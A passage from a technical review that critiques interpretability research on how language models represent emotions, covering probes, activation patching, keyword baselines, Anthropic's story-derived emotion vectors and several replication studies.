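The emotional vignettes are more vivid than their neutral counterparts, so a probe might detect vividness instead of emotion. To check this, Keeman wrote 24 detailed neutral texts about subjects such as watchmaking, tidal flats and canal locks, similar to the vignettes in length and sentence structure. The probe for the smallest instruction-tuned model classified none of them as emotional. The average probability it assigned to a text being emotional was 0.04, and the highest was 0.34, for a description of a salt flat.

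This is good evidence against vividness as the explanation. Keeman's comparison with the emotional vignettes, which averaged 0.999, is less informative because the probe had been trained on those vignettes. The vivid texts also leave out human stakes, conflict, urgency and danger, so a probe that detects people in trouble would pass this test without detecting what they feel.

Keeman also tracked the scores across layers, and the average for the vivid neutral texts fell from 0.32 at layer 0 to below 0.17 by layer 7. Keeman treats the layer 0 probe as, in effect, a classifier that uses the words without their context, and the decline as evidence that the model works out the meaning. But a colon has the same embedding after every text, so if layer 0 were only the embedding, as Keeman describes it, every text would get the same score. The published scores vary, so the layer 0 reading must include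 at least some attention to earlier tokens and is not a clean measure of what the words alone provide.

### Transfer between the two sets

The probes that Keeman trained on texts with emotion words scored 0.809 to 0.943 on the vignettes, far above guessing. A probe that recognized only words such as "devastated" would do no better than guessing on texts without them, so these probes had learned something more general than a list of emotion words.

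The transfer could still come from associations between words. Barenholtz ran a similar test with static word vectors, which ignore context. Each emotion's direction was the vector for its name minus the average vector for the other emotions' names. On stories that avoid naming the emotion, these directions had an average AUROC of 0.75 to 0.80. Words such as "grief" and "funeral" have similar vectors because they occur in similar texts, so a direction built from an emotion's name can transfer to some extent to stories that describe its usual circumstances. The stories and emotions differ from Keeman's, so the numbers are only roughly comparable. But the lowest transfer score in the table, 0.809, is barely above this range, while the larger models exceed the range by more than 0.10.

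Transfer in the other direction was better in every model, at 0.924 to 0.961. Keeman argues that training on the vignettes gives the probe a purer emotion signal. A simpler possibility is that the texts with emotion words are easier to classify. They include both a situation and a word for the emotion, and probes trained on them scored almost 1.000 on other texts from the same set. Any reasonable emotion probe might therefore do better on them, whatever its training set.

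### Familiar topics in the test texts

Keeman used five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the texts serves in turn as the test set for a probe trained on the rest. Stratification spread each emotion's texts almost evenly across the folds. *Whether, Not Which* does not report a split that keeps whole topics out of training.

This matters for the eight-way results because a probe could learn to recognize bereavement and label it "grief" without having learned anything that also applies to a ruined career. Twelve vignettes per emotion, divided as evenly as possible into five folds, give two or three per fold. Each vignette shares its emotion and topic with three others, and at most two of those can be in the same fold as it. So whenever a grief vignette about a death was in the test set, the training set contained at least one of the other three, and with random folds it would contain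 about 2.6 of them on average.

This shortcut may not have been available for every emotion. If the same three topics appear with all eight emotions, the topic alone can't identify the emotion. The two Keeman papers are hard to reconcile on how the topics were distributed. The first lists bereavement, career destruction and relationship dissolution as the grief topics. *AIPsy-Affect*, which includes the original vignettes, gives one list for all emotions, starting with financial betrayal, professional violation and medical or institutional failure.

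The shortcut is less of a problem for separating emotional from neutral texts, because the neutral texts cover the same topics.

Keeman tested whether an emotion's vignettes resemble one another across topics more than they resemble vignettes about other emotions. None of the 48 tests (eight emotions in six models) was significant after correction for multiple testing. Grief came closest, with uncorrected *p*-values of 0.006 in the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B and 0.004 in the base Gemma. If the tests were independent and there were no real effects, there would still be about an 8 percent chance of at least two *p*-values below 0.01, so the grief result is suggestive at best. The nonsignificant results are also only weak evidence against an effect, since Keeman estimates that most of the tests had only a 20 to 40 percent chance of detecting effects of the observed size.

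A researcher could easily run the missing test by training the probe on grief vignettes about careers and relationships, then testing it on the vignettes about a death. The researcher would split the vignettes for the other emotions in the same way, then repeat the test with each of the other topics held out in turn.

### Switching off layers

Keeman also zeroed the output of one attention or feed-forward layer at a time and measured how much worse the model became at naming the emotion. The table shows how many layers lowered accuracy by more than 20 percent when zeroed.

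| Model | Attention, with emotion words | Attention, without | Feed-forward, with emotion words | Feed-forward, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instruct | 1 | 12 | 4 | 14 |
| Llama 1B, base | 2 | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Llama 8B, instruct | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 8B, base | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemma 9B, instruct | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 9B, base | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The small models depend on far more layers to name a text's emotion when it contains no emotion words. Keeman takes this to mean that the model has to combine information across most of its depth, while an emotion word provides a shortcut. That seems plausible, but the task is also harder without emotion words. If the model only slightly prefers "grief" to "terror" on a vignette, even minor damage can reverse the answer, but the same damage may not matter when the text contains "devastated". The result also doesn't show whether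 the model tracks meaning or wording, since a model that adds up weak clues from dozens of ordinary words would be just as fragile.

In the instruction-tuned 1B model, removing attention at layer 9 reduced accuracy the most, by 52.5 percent on texts with emotion words and by 91.7 percent on the vignettes. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, had already found that layer 9 is where the answer position in this model starts attending to the emotionally important words of a text. The model therefore seems to gather its evidence at about the same layer for both kinds of text, without a separate route for emotion words.

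### Clustering by text type

If a model represents grief in the same way however the text conveys it, grief texts from the two sets should lie close together. Keeman measured this with the silhouette score. For each text, let *a* be its average distance to the other texts in its group and *b* its average distance to the texts in the nearest other group. The score is

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

and the average over all texts is near 1 for tight, well-separated groups and near 0 for overlapping ones. Keeman calculated it once with the eight emotions as the groups and once with the two sets.

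In four of the six models, the texts clustered more by set than by emotion. In the instruction-tuned Gemma, for example, the scores were 0.133 for the sets and 0.038 for the emotions. The exceptions were the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B (0.066 for the sets and 0.091 for the emotions) and the base Gemma (0.072 and 0.089). All these scores are low, so neither grouping is distinct.

The result shows that a probe can identify an emotion very accurately even when the emotion accounts for little of how the texts are arranged. It doesn't show that emotion words dominate the model's representation, because the sets also differ in length, style and narrator. The comparison also somewhat favors the sets, since with eight groups the nearest other group is often a similar emotion, which makes *b* smaller.

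### How patching was scored

Keeman's causal evidence for two mechanisms comes from activation patching, which copies a model's internal activity on one text (the source) into its processing of another (the target). Keeman copied activity at the answer position from texts with emotion words into vignettes. In each of the three models with separate figures, the patch succeeded in 7 of 8 same-emotion pairs at the best layer, and in all 17 pairs whose emotions differed. Keeman reports the same pattern in all six models, and infers that the patch carries a general signal that the text is emotional and that the model then correctly identifies the target's emotion by itself.

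This inference conflicts with the stated scoring rule, which counts a patch as successful if the model's prediction shifts toward the source's emotion. By that rule, 17 successes out of 17 mean that the prediction always shifted that way, for example toward rage if the source was about rage and the target about grief. The patch would then carry a particular emotion, which is the opposite of Keeman's conclusion.

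The conclusion makes sense only if success means that the model answers "grief". But then a patch that did nothing would also succeed whenever the model already answered correctly, and Keeman doesn't report the success rate without a patch. The paper's baseline is 12.5 percent, the rate for guessing among eight labels, which is the wrong comparison for a model that can usually name the emotion.

In each of the three models reported separately, the two conditions also differ by a single failure. If both conditions had the same true success rate, one failure among the 25 pairs would fall among the 8 same-emotion pairs 32 percent of the time. The agreement between models makes chance a less likely explanation, unless the same difficult pair caused most of the failures.

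Tak and colleagues, whose method Keeman set out to replicate, avoided this ambiguity. They used only texts that the model had already labelled correctly, always paired texts with different emotions, and counted a success when the model's answer became the source's emotion, so a patch with no effect counted as a failure. Copying the residual stream worked from the middle layers onward in all ten of their models. They expected this in the final layers, because by then the stream at the answer position contains most of what determines the answer. If Keeman scored patches in the same way, perfect transfer at layer 26 of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers would be unsurprising and weak evidence of a general emotional signal.

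Neutral sources would directly test for that signal. Keeman's explanation would have real support if copying from any emotional text, but not from neutral texts, made the model more likely to name the target's emotion correctly.

### The AIPsy-Affect battery

In April 2026, Keeman released *AIPsy-Affect*, which expands the original vignettes into a set of 480 texts. It has 192 peak-intensity vignettes, four for each combination of eight emotions and six topics, and a matched neutral text for each vignette. The other 96 texts are 48 vignettes of moderate intensity and 48 vivid neutral texts, which describe things like a lathe cutting brass or a ship moving along a coast.

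The main improvement is the matched pairs, which set each emotional vignette against a neutral version. In one rage vignette, a father has thrown papers across the floor. His daughter's college fund is empty, and his brother's signature is on a form for six withdrawals, each just under the reporting limit. The week of the last withdrawal, the brother advised him to save more for her. The father picks up the phone, puts it down and picks it up again. In the neutral version, he has sorted the papers on a table. The fund has grown by 4 percent, the brother co-signed the account, and the six transactions are automatic deposits. The father checks his phone and updates a spreadsheet.

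The versions have 82 and 81 words and share their characters and most of their objects. A probe that separates them can't be using the topic, the length or an emotion word. But it could use "thrown", "zero" or "withdrawal", which appear only in the rage version, or it could detect theft instead of rage. The rage version also has eight sentences, the last three very short, while the neutral version has six and ends with a long one. Short sentences and fragments are common in tense fiction, and a probe could learn this pattern if it recurs across the pairs.

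Keeman checked the texts with three existing tools. One was VADER, which scores sentiment from a list of words and a few rules. It rated the vignettes as more negative than their neutral versions. The published test statistic, *U*, counts how often a vignette outscores a neutral text, so it converts directly into an AUROC:

$$1-\frac{U}{n_1 n_2}=1-\frac{11{,}500.5}{192\times192}\approx 0.69$$

The subtraction from 1 is needed because the vignettes have the lower, more negative scores. Keeman found that the strongly positive or negative words behind this result include "wrong", "death" and "died", and that none of them names an emotion. VADER also can't distinguish the emotions, since it gives the typical amazement vignette a negative score and the typical grief vignette a slightly positive one.

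The most sophisticated tool was a small transformer trained to sort Reddit comments into seven classes. It gave the vignettes an average probability of 0.44 of being emotional, compared with 0.29 for the moderate ones and 0.24 for the neutral versions. Its test statistic corresponds to an AUROC of 0.73, only slightly above VADER's 0.69, so reading words in context gave it little advantage over a word list.

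The classifier named the right emotion for 5.2 percent of the vignettes and 82.5 percent of a comparison set with emotion words, again from crowd-enVENT. Random guessing among the seven classes would be right 14.3 percent of the time. Keeman interprets the low score as another case of a system that can detect emotion without identifying it. The classifier must often have chosen "neutral", since it gave all emotions together an average probability of only 0.44. That answer counts as wrong for every vignette, which probably helps explain the very low score. Third-person stories also differ from Reddit comments, so part of the gap may reflect the type of text.

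The 5.2 percent therefore shows only that the vignettes are hard for one existing classifier. In the earlier study, probes trained on the vignettes sorted the eight emotions with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.99, so the emotion isn't necessarily hard to recover from them.

### Is keyword spotting falsified?

*Whether, Not Which* concludes that its results falsify the keyword-spotting hypothesis. They do falsify its narrow form, that probes succeed only because the texts contain words such as "sad" and "furious". The probes work even though nearly all the vignettes lack such words.

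A broader form of the hypothesis survives. A probe might add up weak associations with many ordinary words, none of which names an emotion. Suppose one clue by itself separates emotional from neutral texts with an AUROC of 0.69, as VADER does. If the scores are normally distributed, this corresponds to Cohen's *d* of about 0.70. With *k* independent clues of the same strength, a probe that adds them up reaches

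$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.70\,\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Ten clues give 0.94, twenty give 0.99 and forty give 0.999. Words in real texts are far from independent, and a probe has to learn which ones matter from a limited number of examples, so it would need more clues than this. But near-perfect detection doesn't by itself require anything beyond words.

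Keyword lists are a poor test of whether word choice explains a model's success. Barenholtz describes a dispute over whether language models represent pain. Reviewers found that keyword baselines separated painful from control sentences with an AUROC of at most 0.73, and concluded that the models' success was not due to word choice. Averaged static word vectors then reached 0.85 to 0.88 on the same sentences. The language models still did better, at 0.91 to 1.00, but the word vectors accounted for about half of their lead over the keyword baselines.

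Barenholtz also tested static vectors, which ignore context, on a collection of Reddit comments with 27 emotion labels. They identified the emotions with an average AUROC of 0.79 to 0.82. Leaving out every comment with an emotion word or a synonym reduced this by only about one point. The larger models in Keeman's study lost 1.1 to 1.9 points. A small drop is therefore no evidence that a model has used the context.

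Other studies also find that words alone contain much of the information about emotion. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) built emotion vectors from the input embeddings of Google's model Gemma, before any layer had processed them. The similarities among these vectors closely matched those at layer 31, with a similarity score of 0.882 out of 1. The main exception was arousal, an emotion's intensity, which was largely missing from the embeddings.

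A classifier trained only on word counts can do well. In *From Encoding to Generation*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) sorted descriptions of personal situations into ten emotions. Their best probe, on Llama-3.2-3B, was 63.6 percent accurate. A classifier that used only weighted word counts was 54.6 percent accurate, achieving 83 percent of the probe's improvement over guessing. Many of their texts contain words such as "scared" and "thankful", so the task was easier for the classifier than the vignettes would be. But Keeman reports no such baseline. All the word-based tools in both papers use fixed lists, while the probes learned from the vignettes. A fair comparison would train classifiers on word counts and averaged word vectors, using the same folds as the probes. The pairs in *AIPsy-Affect* would be harder for these classifiers because the two versions in each pair share so much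 vocabulary.

Texts by independent authors would also help. Keeman wrote the vignettes and the neutral texts, judged their intensity and ran the analyses. No panel of readers checked which emotions the texts convey. Keeman acknowledges this, but cites the near-perfect probe results as partial reassurance that the models represent the vignettes as emotional. That reasoning is circular, because the vignettes are supposed to test what the probes detect. A probe may also learn one writer's habits, such as ending tense scenes with fragments. Keido Labs, Keeman's research group, designs the texts, runs the experiments and evaluates the effects on its own platform. The battery is public, so others can check the texts. Keeman also plans a version by several clinicians.

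### Words for loss that remain

The remaining vocabulary is a particular problem for grief. "Urn" isn't an emotion word, but it is strongly associated with death, and the keyword-free texts of *AIPsy-Affect* contain "died" and "death" eight times each. A feature for funerals could be active on the kitchen-table scene without tracking anyone's sadness. Banning these words too would help only a little, because the writer would use hospital beds and black coats instead, and a probe could learn those.

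It is more useful to keep the words and change what happened. For the kitchen-table scene, a control could be:

"She had set the table for two, but he was still upstairs and his coffee was cold. By his plate lay his new passport photo and a small urn she had bought for the herb garden."

The objects are nearly all the same, but nobody has died. A probe that treats this scene as grief is probably relying on the objects. The opposite control describes a death without any of its usual vocabulary:

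"She still bought the marmalade only he had liked. There were eleven jars in the cupboard now, all of them unopened."

Researchers could also test individual features on such pairs. Keeman's results come from probes and, except for the weak clustering result for grief, pool all eight emotions. They therefore don't show whether any single sadness feature would be active on the marmalade text and inactive on the garden urn text. Anthropic's researchers tested their emotion vectors differently, by changing only a number in some scenarios.

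## Emotion vectors built from stories, and what they respond to

Anthropic's emotion vectors are averages over stories, so their responses depend on what the stories about each emotion have in common. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write about 171 emotions, from "afraid" to "worthless". Each story was about a paragraph long and started from one of 100 topics, such as a cancelled surprise party or a childhood home due for demolition. Claude wrote twelve stories for each combination of topic and emotion, or 1,200 per emotion and 205,200 in total.

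### How the averaging works

The researchers fed the stories back into Claude and recorded the residual stream, usually at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. They skipped the first 49 tokens of each story, where the emotion might not be apparent yet. For a story *s* with $T_s$ tokens, the average is

$$\bar{\mathbf{x}}_s=\frac{1}{T_s-49}\sum_{t=50}^{T_s}\mathbf{x}_{s,t}$$

Let $\boldsymbol{\mu}_e$ be the mean of these averages over the 1,200 stories for emotion *e*. The raw emotion vector is

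$$\mathbf{v}_e=\boldsymbol{\mu}_e-\frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'}\boldsymbol{\mu}_{e'}$$

The subtraction removes whatever all the stories share, such as having a main character with feelings. It also largely removes the topics, because each topic appears twelve times under every emotion. In one topic, a person discovers that someone has cut down a tree they planted as a child. In a happy version, a woman is glad that the tree made way for a children's hospital, and in a guilty one, a man regrets that he stopped visiting it. Felled trees should therefore contribute about equally to the happy, guilty and sad averages, so the sadness vector shouldn't simply point toward the loss of a tree. Comparing sad texts with neutral ones would not control for topic in this way.

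Differences in how Claude writes about each emotion remain in the vectors. Two of the five sad stories in the appendix describe a hollow feeling in someone's chest, and in another a woman's mascara runs in the rain. If hollow chests are much more common in the sad stories than in the rest, the sadness vector will partly point toward that image.

Sofroniew and colleagues found that things unrelated to emotion sometimes influenced activity along the raw vectors. To reduce this, they had a model write neutral conversations and computed the principal components, the directions along which activity on these conversations varies most. They took the leading components $\mathbf{u}_1,\mathbf{u}_2,\dots$ until these accounted for half the variance, and removed them from each vector:

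$$\tilde{\mathbf{v}}_e=\mathbf{v}_e-\sum_j(\mathbf{v}_e\cdot\mathbf{u}_j)\,\mathbf{u}_j$$

This removes variation that is common in neutral text, such as the difference between programming questions and history questions. It probably removes little of the variation that comes from mentions of hollow chests, which are rare in neutral conversations. In Claude, the step reduced token-to-token fluctuations but did not change the qualitative findings.

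The same step matters much more in some other models. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) built vectors for eight emotions in two small Qwen2.5 models. At the layers they used, a single direction accounted for over 99 percent of the variance in neutral text, so the half-variance rule removed only that direction. Averaged over all layers, this step raised the AUROC for telling one emotion from the others from 0.616 to 0.883 in the smaller model and from 0.611 to 0.891 in the larger one. The removed direction is probably similar to the one that dominates activity in Qwen-2.5-7B, which is larger than both models.

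The choice of stories also affects the vectors. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) used the same 171 emotions and 100 topics, but with stories by two smaller models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. It had only nine stories per emotion, so each emotion covered at most nine topics, and the effects of topic could not cancel out as they do in Anthropic's design. The vectors' correlation with human ratings of arousal peaked at about 0.2 with one model's stories and above 0.4 with the other's.

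### What the story prompt barred

Anthropic prompted Claude to convey the target emotion through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and circumstances, and never to use the emotion's name or any direct synonym. The sadness vector is therefore not an average over texts full of the word "sad".

Anthropic's rule is looser than the one in *AIPsy-Affect*, which also bans related words such as "fury" for rage and phrases such as "lost his temper". Keeman checked those texts against a list of emotion words and rewrote any that broke the rule. Keeman's original vignettes also avoid descriptions of inner states, while Anthropic's prompt asks for them, so "Her chest felt hollow" would be allowed under Anthropic's rule but not under Keeman's.

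Claude seems to follow the instruction not to name the emotion. Adam Hollowell tested this for *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, published in September 2026. Anthropic had not released its stories, so Hollowell generated 205,200 new ones with the same prompt and version of Claude, and read 300 of them. None used the name of its own emotion or an obvious variant, and 298 clearly conveyed the emotion. Finding no violations in 300 stories is compatible with a violation rate of up to about 1 percent, or roughly 2,000 stories in the full set.

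The ban on synonyms is less reliable. One of Anthropic's published happy stories describes a laugh as "surprised and delighted", although "delighted" is close to "happy" and is itself one of the 171 emotions. A sad story mentions a girl's "devastated face". The prompt also allows words for other emotions, so a story about guilt can describe a proud grandmother with tears in her eyes. Barenholtz generated 1,300 stories and neutral dialogues with Anthropic's prompts for twelve emotions and discarded 493 (38 percent), almost all because they named an emotion. Hollowell discarded none of 300 stories but checked only for each story's own label, which may explain much of the gap.

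A few stray words would have little influence on an average over 1,200 stories. Ordinary vocabulary is a bigger concern. Barenholtz could sort the remaining stories by emotion fairly well using only averaged word vectors, so their words differ systematically between emotions. An average over the stories will include some of that difference.

### Twelve messages that do not name the emotion

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the vectors detect emotions that a text only implies. They wrote twelve short user messages to Claude, each meant to imply a different emotion. The sad one begins "My dog passed away this morning after fourteen years together", and the user then wonders what to do with the dog's things. The researchers compared Claude's activity just before its reply with all twelve vectors, and the vector for the intended emotion was generally the closest match.

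This rules out a vector that responds only to the emotion's name, but the vector could still respond to the vocabulary of loss, because "passed away" is one of the most common English phrases for death. Some of the other messages describe feelings directly. The guilty user feels "terrible", and the user in the loving message feels "grateful", which is another of the 171 emotion words.

Two more messages would make the dog test more informative. The first would reuse most of the words but describe a happy event: "My dog passed his exam this morning after fourteen weeks of lessons. I don't know where to put all his ribbons." The second would imply that the dog had died without using the phrase: "I filled his bowl this morning out of habit. Fourteen years, and now I don't know what to do with all his things." A sadness vector should be much more active on the second message than on the first.

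The researchers read the activity at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. In a separate set of eight messages, emotion-vector activity at that colon correlated at 0.87 with average activity during Claude's reply, compared with 0.59 for activity at the punctuation ending the user's message. The reading on the dog message may therefore largely reflect the condolences Claude is about to write. The "loving" vector was active on all twelve messages, including one about a burglar, which makes sense if activity at the colon reflects a caring reply more than the user's state.

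Other researchers have repeated the test with mixed results. Hong (2026), in *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, built all 171 vectors in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The intended emotion ranked first among the twelve vectors for nine of the twelve messages. Its average rank was 1.33, so it must have ranked second for two of the other messages and third for one. In an earlier run with 30 emotions and 1,500 stories, the intended emotion ranked first for only six messages, and its average rank was 3.17.

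Hollowell also tested Google's Gemma 2 27B, a base model, which has learned to continue text but not to act as an assistant. The test failed under its original scoring rule because the intended vector did not have the highest activity in any of the twelve scenarios. The vectors had very different baselines. Suppose the "tired" vector is at about 9 on every text, while the sadness vector rises from its usual 2 to 5 on the dog message. The sadness vector has clearly responded, but the "tired" vector is still higher.

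When Hollowell subtracted each vector's average over the twelve scenarios, the intended emotion ranked in the top 15 of 171 in every scenario. Guessing would achieve that in any one scenario only about 9 percent of the time. But Hollowell chose this correction after seeing the first result fail, and treats the outcome as suggestive rather than conclusive. The top 15 is also a lenient standard for sadness, because the list includes many similar words, such as "unhappy", "miserable", "heartbroken" and "gloomy".

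### Messages in which only a number changes

Sofroniew and colleagues also wrote templates in which only a number changes, and that number determines how alarming or pleasant the message is. One is "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", with doses from safe to dangerous. The other words stay the same, so emotion words and topic vocabulary cannot explain a change in activity. The researchers concluded that the vectors track the meaning of the message rather than surface patterns.

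A second Tylenol message makes this more convincing because its tone conflicts with the danger. The user feels "really great", says all the pain is gone and asks for help getting more. When the dose goes from 1,000 to 8,000 mg, the "terrified" vector becomes more active even though the user still sounds delighted. A vector that responded only to cheerful or frightened wording should barely change. The result also shows that the vector does not simply track the user's feelings. It seems to reflect the model's assessment of the situation, or its upcoming concerned reply.

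Hong repeated the number test with six templates, measuring the "afraid", "happy", "sad" and "calm" vectors on each. Of the 24 trends, 19 went in the expected direction. If the trends were independent coin tosses, 19 or more would land heads only about 0.3 percent of the time. But they are not independent, since a message that activates "afraid" will usually reduce "calm". If the four vectors always changed together, the six templates would provide only six separate tests.

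The number test therefore included the sadness vector, but it didn't test for sadness specifically. Besides the Tylenol template, Hong mentions one about hours without food or drink. Both concern physical danger, so a rise in the sadness vector could reflect general unpleasantness. In both, the larger number is also the worse one, so a vector that rises with any large number would pass the test.

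For sadness, a more suitable template would be "My cousin died last week at the age of {X}." Most readers would find 19 sadder than 94, though the words about death stay the same and nobody is in danger. If the sadness vector were more active for 19 than for 94, neither a detector for words about death nor one for large numbers could explain it. The model could still have learned that people write more sorrowful replies about young deaths, so it would help to measure the vector's activity during the user's message as well as before the reply.

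### What the original researchers doubt

Sofroniew and colleagues found that each vector was usually most active at the parts of the stories that express the emotion or let a reader infer it, which they took as evidence that the vectors mainly represent the emotion. They add that the vectors are "likely still afflicted by some dataset confounds". The check cannot separate sadness from Claude's usual ways of describing it, such as a hollow chest, because those details also express the emotion. The limitations they list, which Hollowell quotes, include a possible bias toward "stereotypical or explicit expressions of emotion".

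There is some evidence that the vectors do not depend on the story format. The researchers built a second set from dialogues between a person and an AI, each with an assigned emotion. On the texts with implied emotions, activity along the dialogue vectors for the current speaker's emotion agreed fairly well with activity along the story vectors, with an average *r*² of 0.66. The dialogues used the same 100 topics as the stories, however, so this comparison is not a fully independent check. Steering with the story vectors also didn't make Claude invent events from the stories.

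Success on generated texts does not guarantee that a probe detects emotion in natural text. The researchers trained a probe, a logistic regression classifier, to distinguish 15 emotions in generated dialogues where a character has an emotion that may be hidden or unrelated to the conversation. On held-out dialogues, it was 39 to 83 percent accurate, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with 6.7 percent for guessing. On natural documents, however, its activity was very low, and the examples that activated it most strongly contained little discernible emotion. The researchers suspect that it had learned quirks of the generated dialogues. The held-out dialogues would have the same quirks, so testing on them could not reveal the problem.

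### Where the vectors peak in ordinary text

Hollowell ran a similar check on the Gemma vectors, using 47,274 documents from public collections of text and chatbot conversations. These vectors resemble Claude's in their overall arrangement, and their main axis correlates at 0.72 with human ratings of how pleasant 45 emotions are, compared with 0.81 in Claude. Vectors with a sensible arrangement can still respond to the wrong things, so Hollowell looked at the token where each vector was most active.

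For 90 of the 171 vectors, or 52.6 percent, the token where the vector peaked could not express an emotion. It was a digit for 36 vectors, punctuation or a symbol for 23, whitespace for 20 and a function word such as "the" for 11. Hollowell calls these tokens structurally non-conceptual. The other 81 vectors peaked on content words, but Hollowell did not judge whether those words were related to the emotion, so the true share of misplaced peaks is probably higher.

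Hollowell put 200 random directions through the same procedure to check whether extreme activity might fall on non-conceptual tokens for any direction. The random directions peaked on those tokens 66.0 percent of the time, versus 51.5 percent for the emotion vectors in this comparison. Much of the problem therefore comes from the model and the documents rather than from the way Anthropic builds emotion vectors. Still, the emotion vectors peak on content words more often than random directions do.

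That difference is less certain than it looks because the emotion vectors are far from independent. Eight of ten vectors related to joy have their highest peak on the same token, and sixteen related to fear have only 72 different peaks among their 320 strongest examples. If all 171 vectors were independent, chance would produce a gap this large between them and the 200 random directions less than 1 percent of the time. But if they amounted to only about 50 independent vectors, the gap would no longer be significant at the usual 5 percent level.

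The digits come from placeholders such as "NAME_1", which replace people's names in one of the collections. The peaks fall on the number. Hollowell gives the example "NAME_1 was overjoyed" and suggests that the vector has found an emotional passage but peaks at the wrong token. But the model has not yet reached "overjoyed" at the digit, so the peak must come from earlier text or from the placeholder itself. Hollowell also notes that language models partly summarize sentiment at names and punctuation, so some of these peaks may be useful to the model. Removing the emotion vectors only at these tokens would show whether the peaks matter.

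Hollowell also took the 20 documents with the strongest activity for each vector, 3,420 in all, counting a document once for each vector it appears under. Only 148, or 4.3 percent, contained the word for that vector's emotion. If a vector only detected the word "sad", nearly all of its strongest examples would contain that word, so the vectors are clearly not detectors for their own names.

The count is much weaker evidence about emotional vocabulary in general. It includes only documents that contain the exact label as a whole word, so a document full of "sadness", "grief" and "tears" would not count for the "sad" vector. Many of the labels, such as "droopy" and "vindictive", are also rare in any text. A passage without the label may also not convey the emotion at all. Most of the strongest passages for "desperate" and "surprised" had no relevant emotional content, and a patent for a combustion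 engine was among the top examples for both.

The vector peaked on the word in only 9 of the 148 documents that contain it, or 6.1 percent. Hollowell correctly concludes that the vector usually peaks elsewhere even when the word is present, but 6.1 percent is still far above chance. The strongest documents average about 1,150 tokens, so a randomly chosen token would land on a single occurrence of the word less than 0.1 percent of the time. The word, or the text just before it, seems to raise the vector's activity.

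Hollowell offers two further results as signs that the vectors track emotion. First, vectors with similar directions also tend to be active on the same tokens, and the two measures of similarity correlate at 0.907. Some agreement follows from geometry alone. If the model's activity varied equally in all directions, the correlation between activity along two vectors would equal their cosine similarity, whatever the vectors represented.

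Second, every vector is more active on its own stories than on natural text, by between 1.0 and 3.9 standard deviations of its activity on natural text. A difference is expected because the vectors were built from these stories, but its size shows which vectors separate their stories least from ordinary text. The difference is below 1.2 for "unhappy", "troubled", "upset" and "hurt", and above 3.8 for "playful" and "sleepy". Hollowell suspects that the first group scores low because generic language about distress is common in ordinary text. If so, some vectors close to sadness will not reliably distinguish it from everyday complaints.

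### Emotion or just positive and negative

A sadness vector could also score well by detecting only that a text is negative. Khan and colleagues examined the overlap between emotion and sentiment in a November 2026 study. They built vectors for joy, love, excitement, gratitude, sadness, anger, fear and disgust from 7,417 labelled Reddit comments, subtracting the mean of the other seven emotions from each emotion's average. The comments could include phrases like "I'm so sad", and the study doesn't control for emotion words.

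Khan and colleagues computed a sentiment direction by subtracting the average activity on negative texts from the average on positive ones. This direction has a large overlap with the emotion vectors. Between 41 and 67 percent of its squared length lay within the space that the emotion vectors span, compared with about 1 percent or less for random spaces of the same size.

They then trained probes to classify tweets as positive or negative from the eight emotion scores alone. The probes were 88.7 percent accurate in the smaller model and 90.7 percent in the larger one. Accuracy was 53 to 54 percent with random directions, and 91.7 and 93.5 percent for probes using the model's full activity. On sentences from movie reviews, accuracy was about 80 percent with the emotion scores and about 62 percent with random directions.

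A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, so the researchers also removed the emotion space from the model's activity and had the model classify 600 tweets. For comparison, they removed random spaces instead and averaged the results over 50 of them.

| Removed from the model's activity | Accuracy, smaller model | Accuracy, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.17% | 87.50% |
| A random space | 86.39% | 87.04% |
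| The whole emotion space | 77.83% | 77.83% |
| Part of the emotion space, matched to the random removal | 84.00% | 85.94% |

Removing the whole emotion space lowers the score by more than nine points, but comparing this with removing a random space of the same size is unfair because the model has much more activity in the emotion space. In the smaller model, removing the emotion space takes away 4.66 percent of the activity's squared length, compared with 0.77 percent for a random space. The last row corrects for this by removing only a fraction β of the emotion component, chosen for each tweet to match the disturbance from removing a random space. The squared length of the disturbance is proportional to β², so β is typically about √(0.77/4.66) = 0.41 in the smaller model. It is about 0.21 in the larger one.

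With the disturbance matched, removing the emotion space lowers accuracy on 600 tweets by 2.39 points more than removing a random space in the smaller model (about 14 tweets) and 1.10 points more in the larger one (about 7). Both differences are still significant after correcting for eight comparisons, though a stricter set of confidence intervals excludes zero only for the smaller model. The researchers had inspected these tweets before the final analysis. On 600 movie-review sentences, the extra drops are 0.66 and 0.57 points, and neither is significant after correction.

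Steering gave clearer results. Adding the cleaned sadness vector pushed both models toward calling a tweet negative, and all eight emotion vectors had the expected effect. The sentiment direction had the strongest effect. A combined vector for positive against negative emotions beat all 50 random directions, but only after cleanup with neutral text.

Khan and colleagues also tested whether emotion scores could correct the models' own sentiment judgments. On tweets, adding the scores to a classifier that already used the model's preference for "positive" or "negative" raised accuracy by 6.26 and 1.55 points. The benefit mostly disappeared on 20,000 Amazon reviews, where the change ranged from -0.30 to +1.58 points.

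They conclude that their results do not establish a mechanism specific to emotion. Random directions are a weak comparison for testing this because they contain almost no sentiment. A better comparison would use directions that overlap with sentiment as much as the emotion vectors do, but come from texts that are positive or negative without being emotional, such as product ratings.

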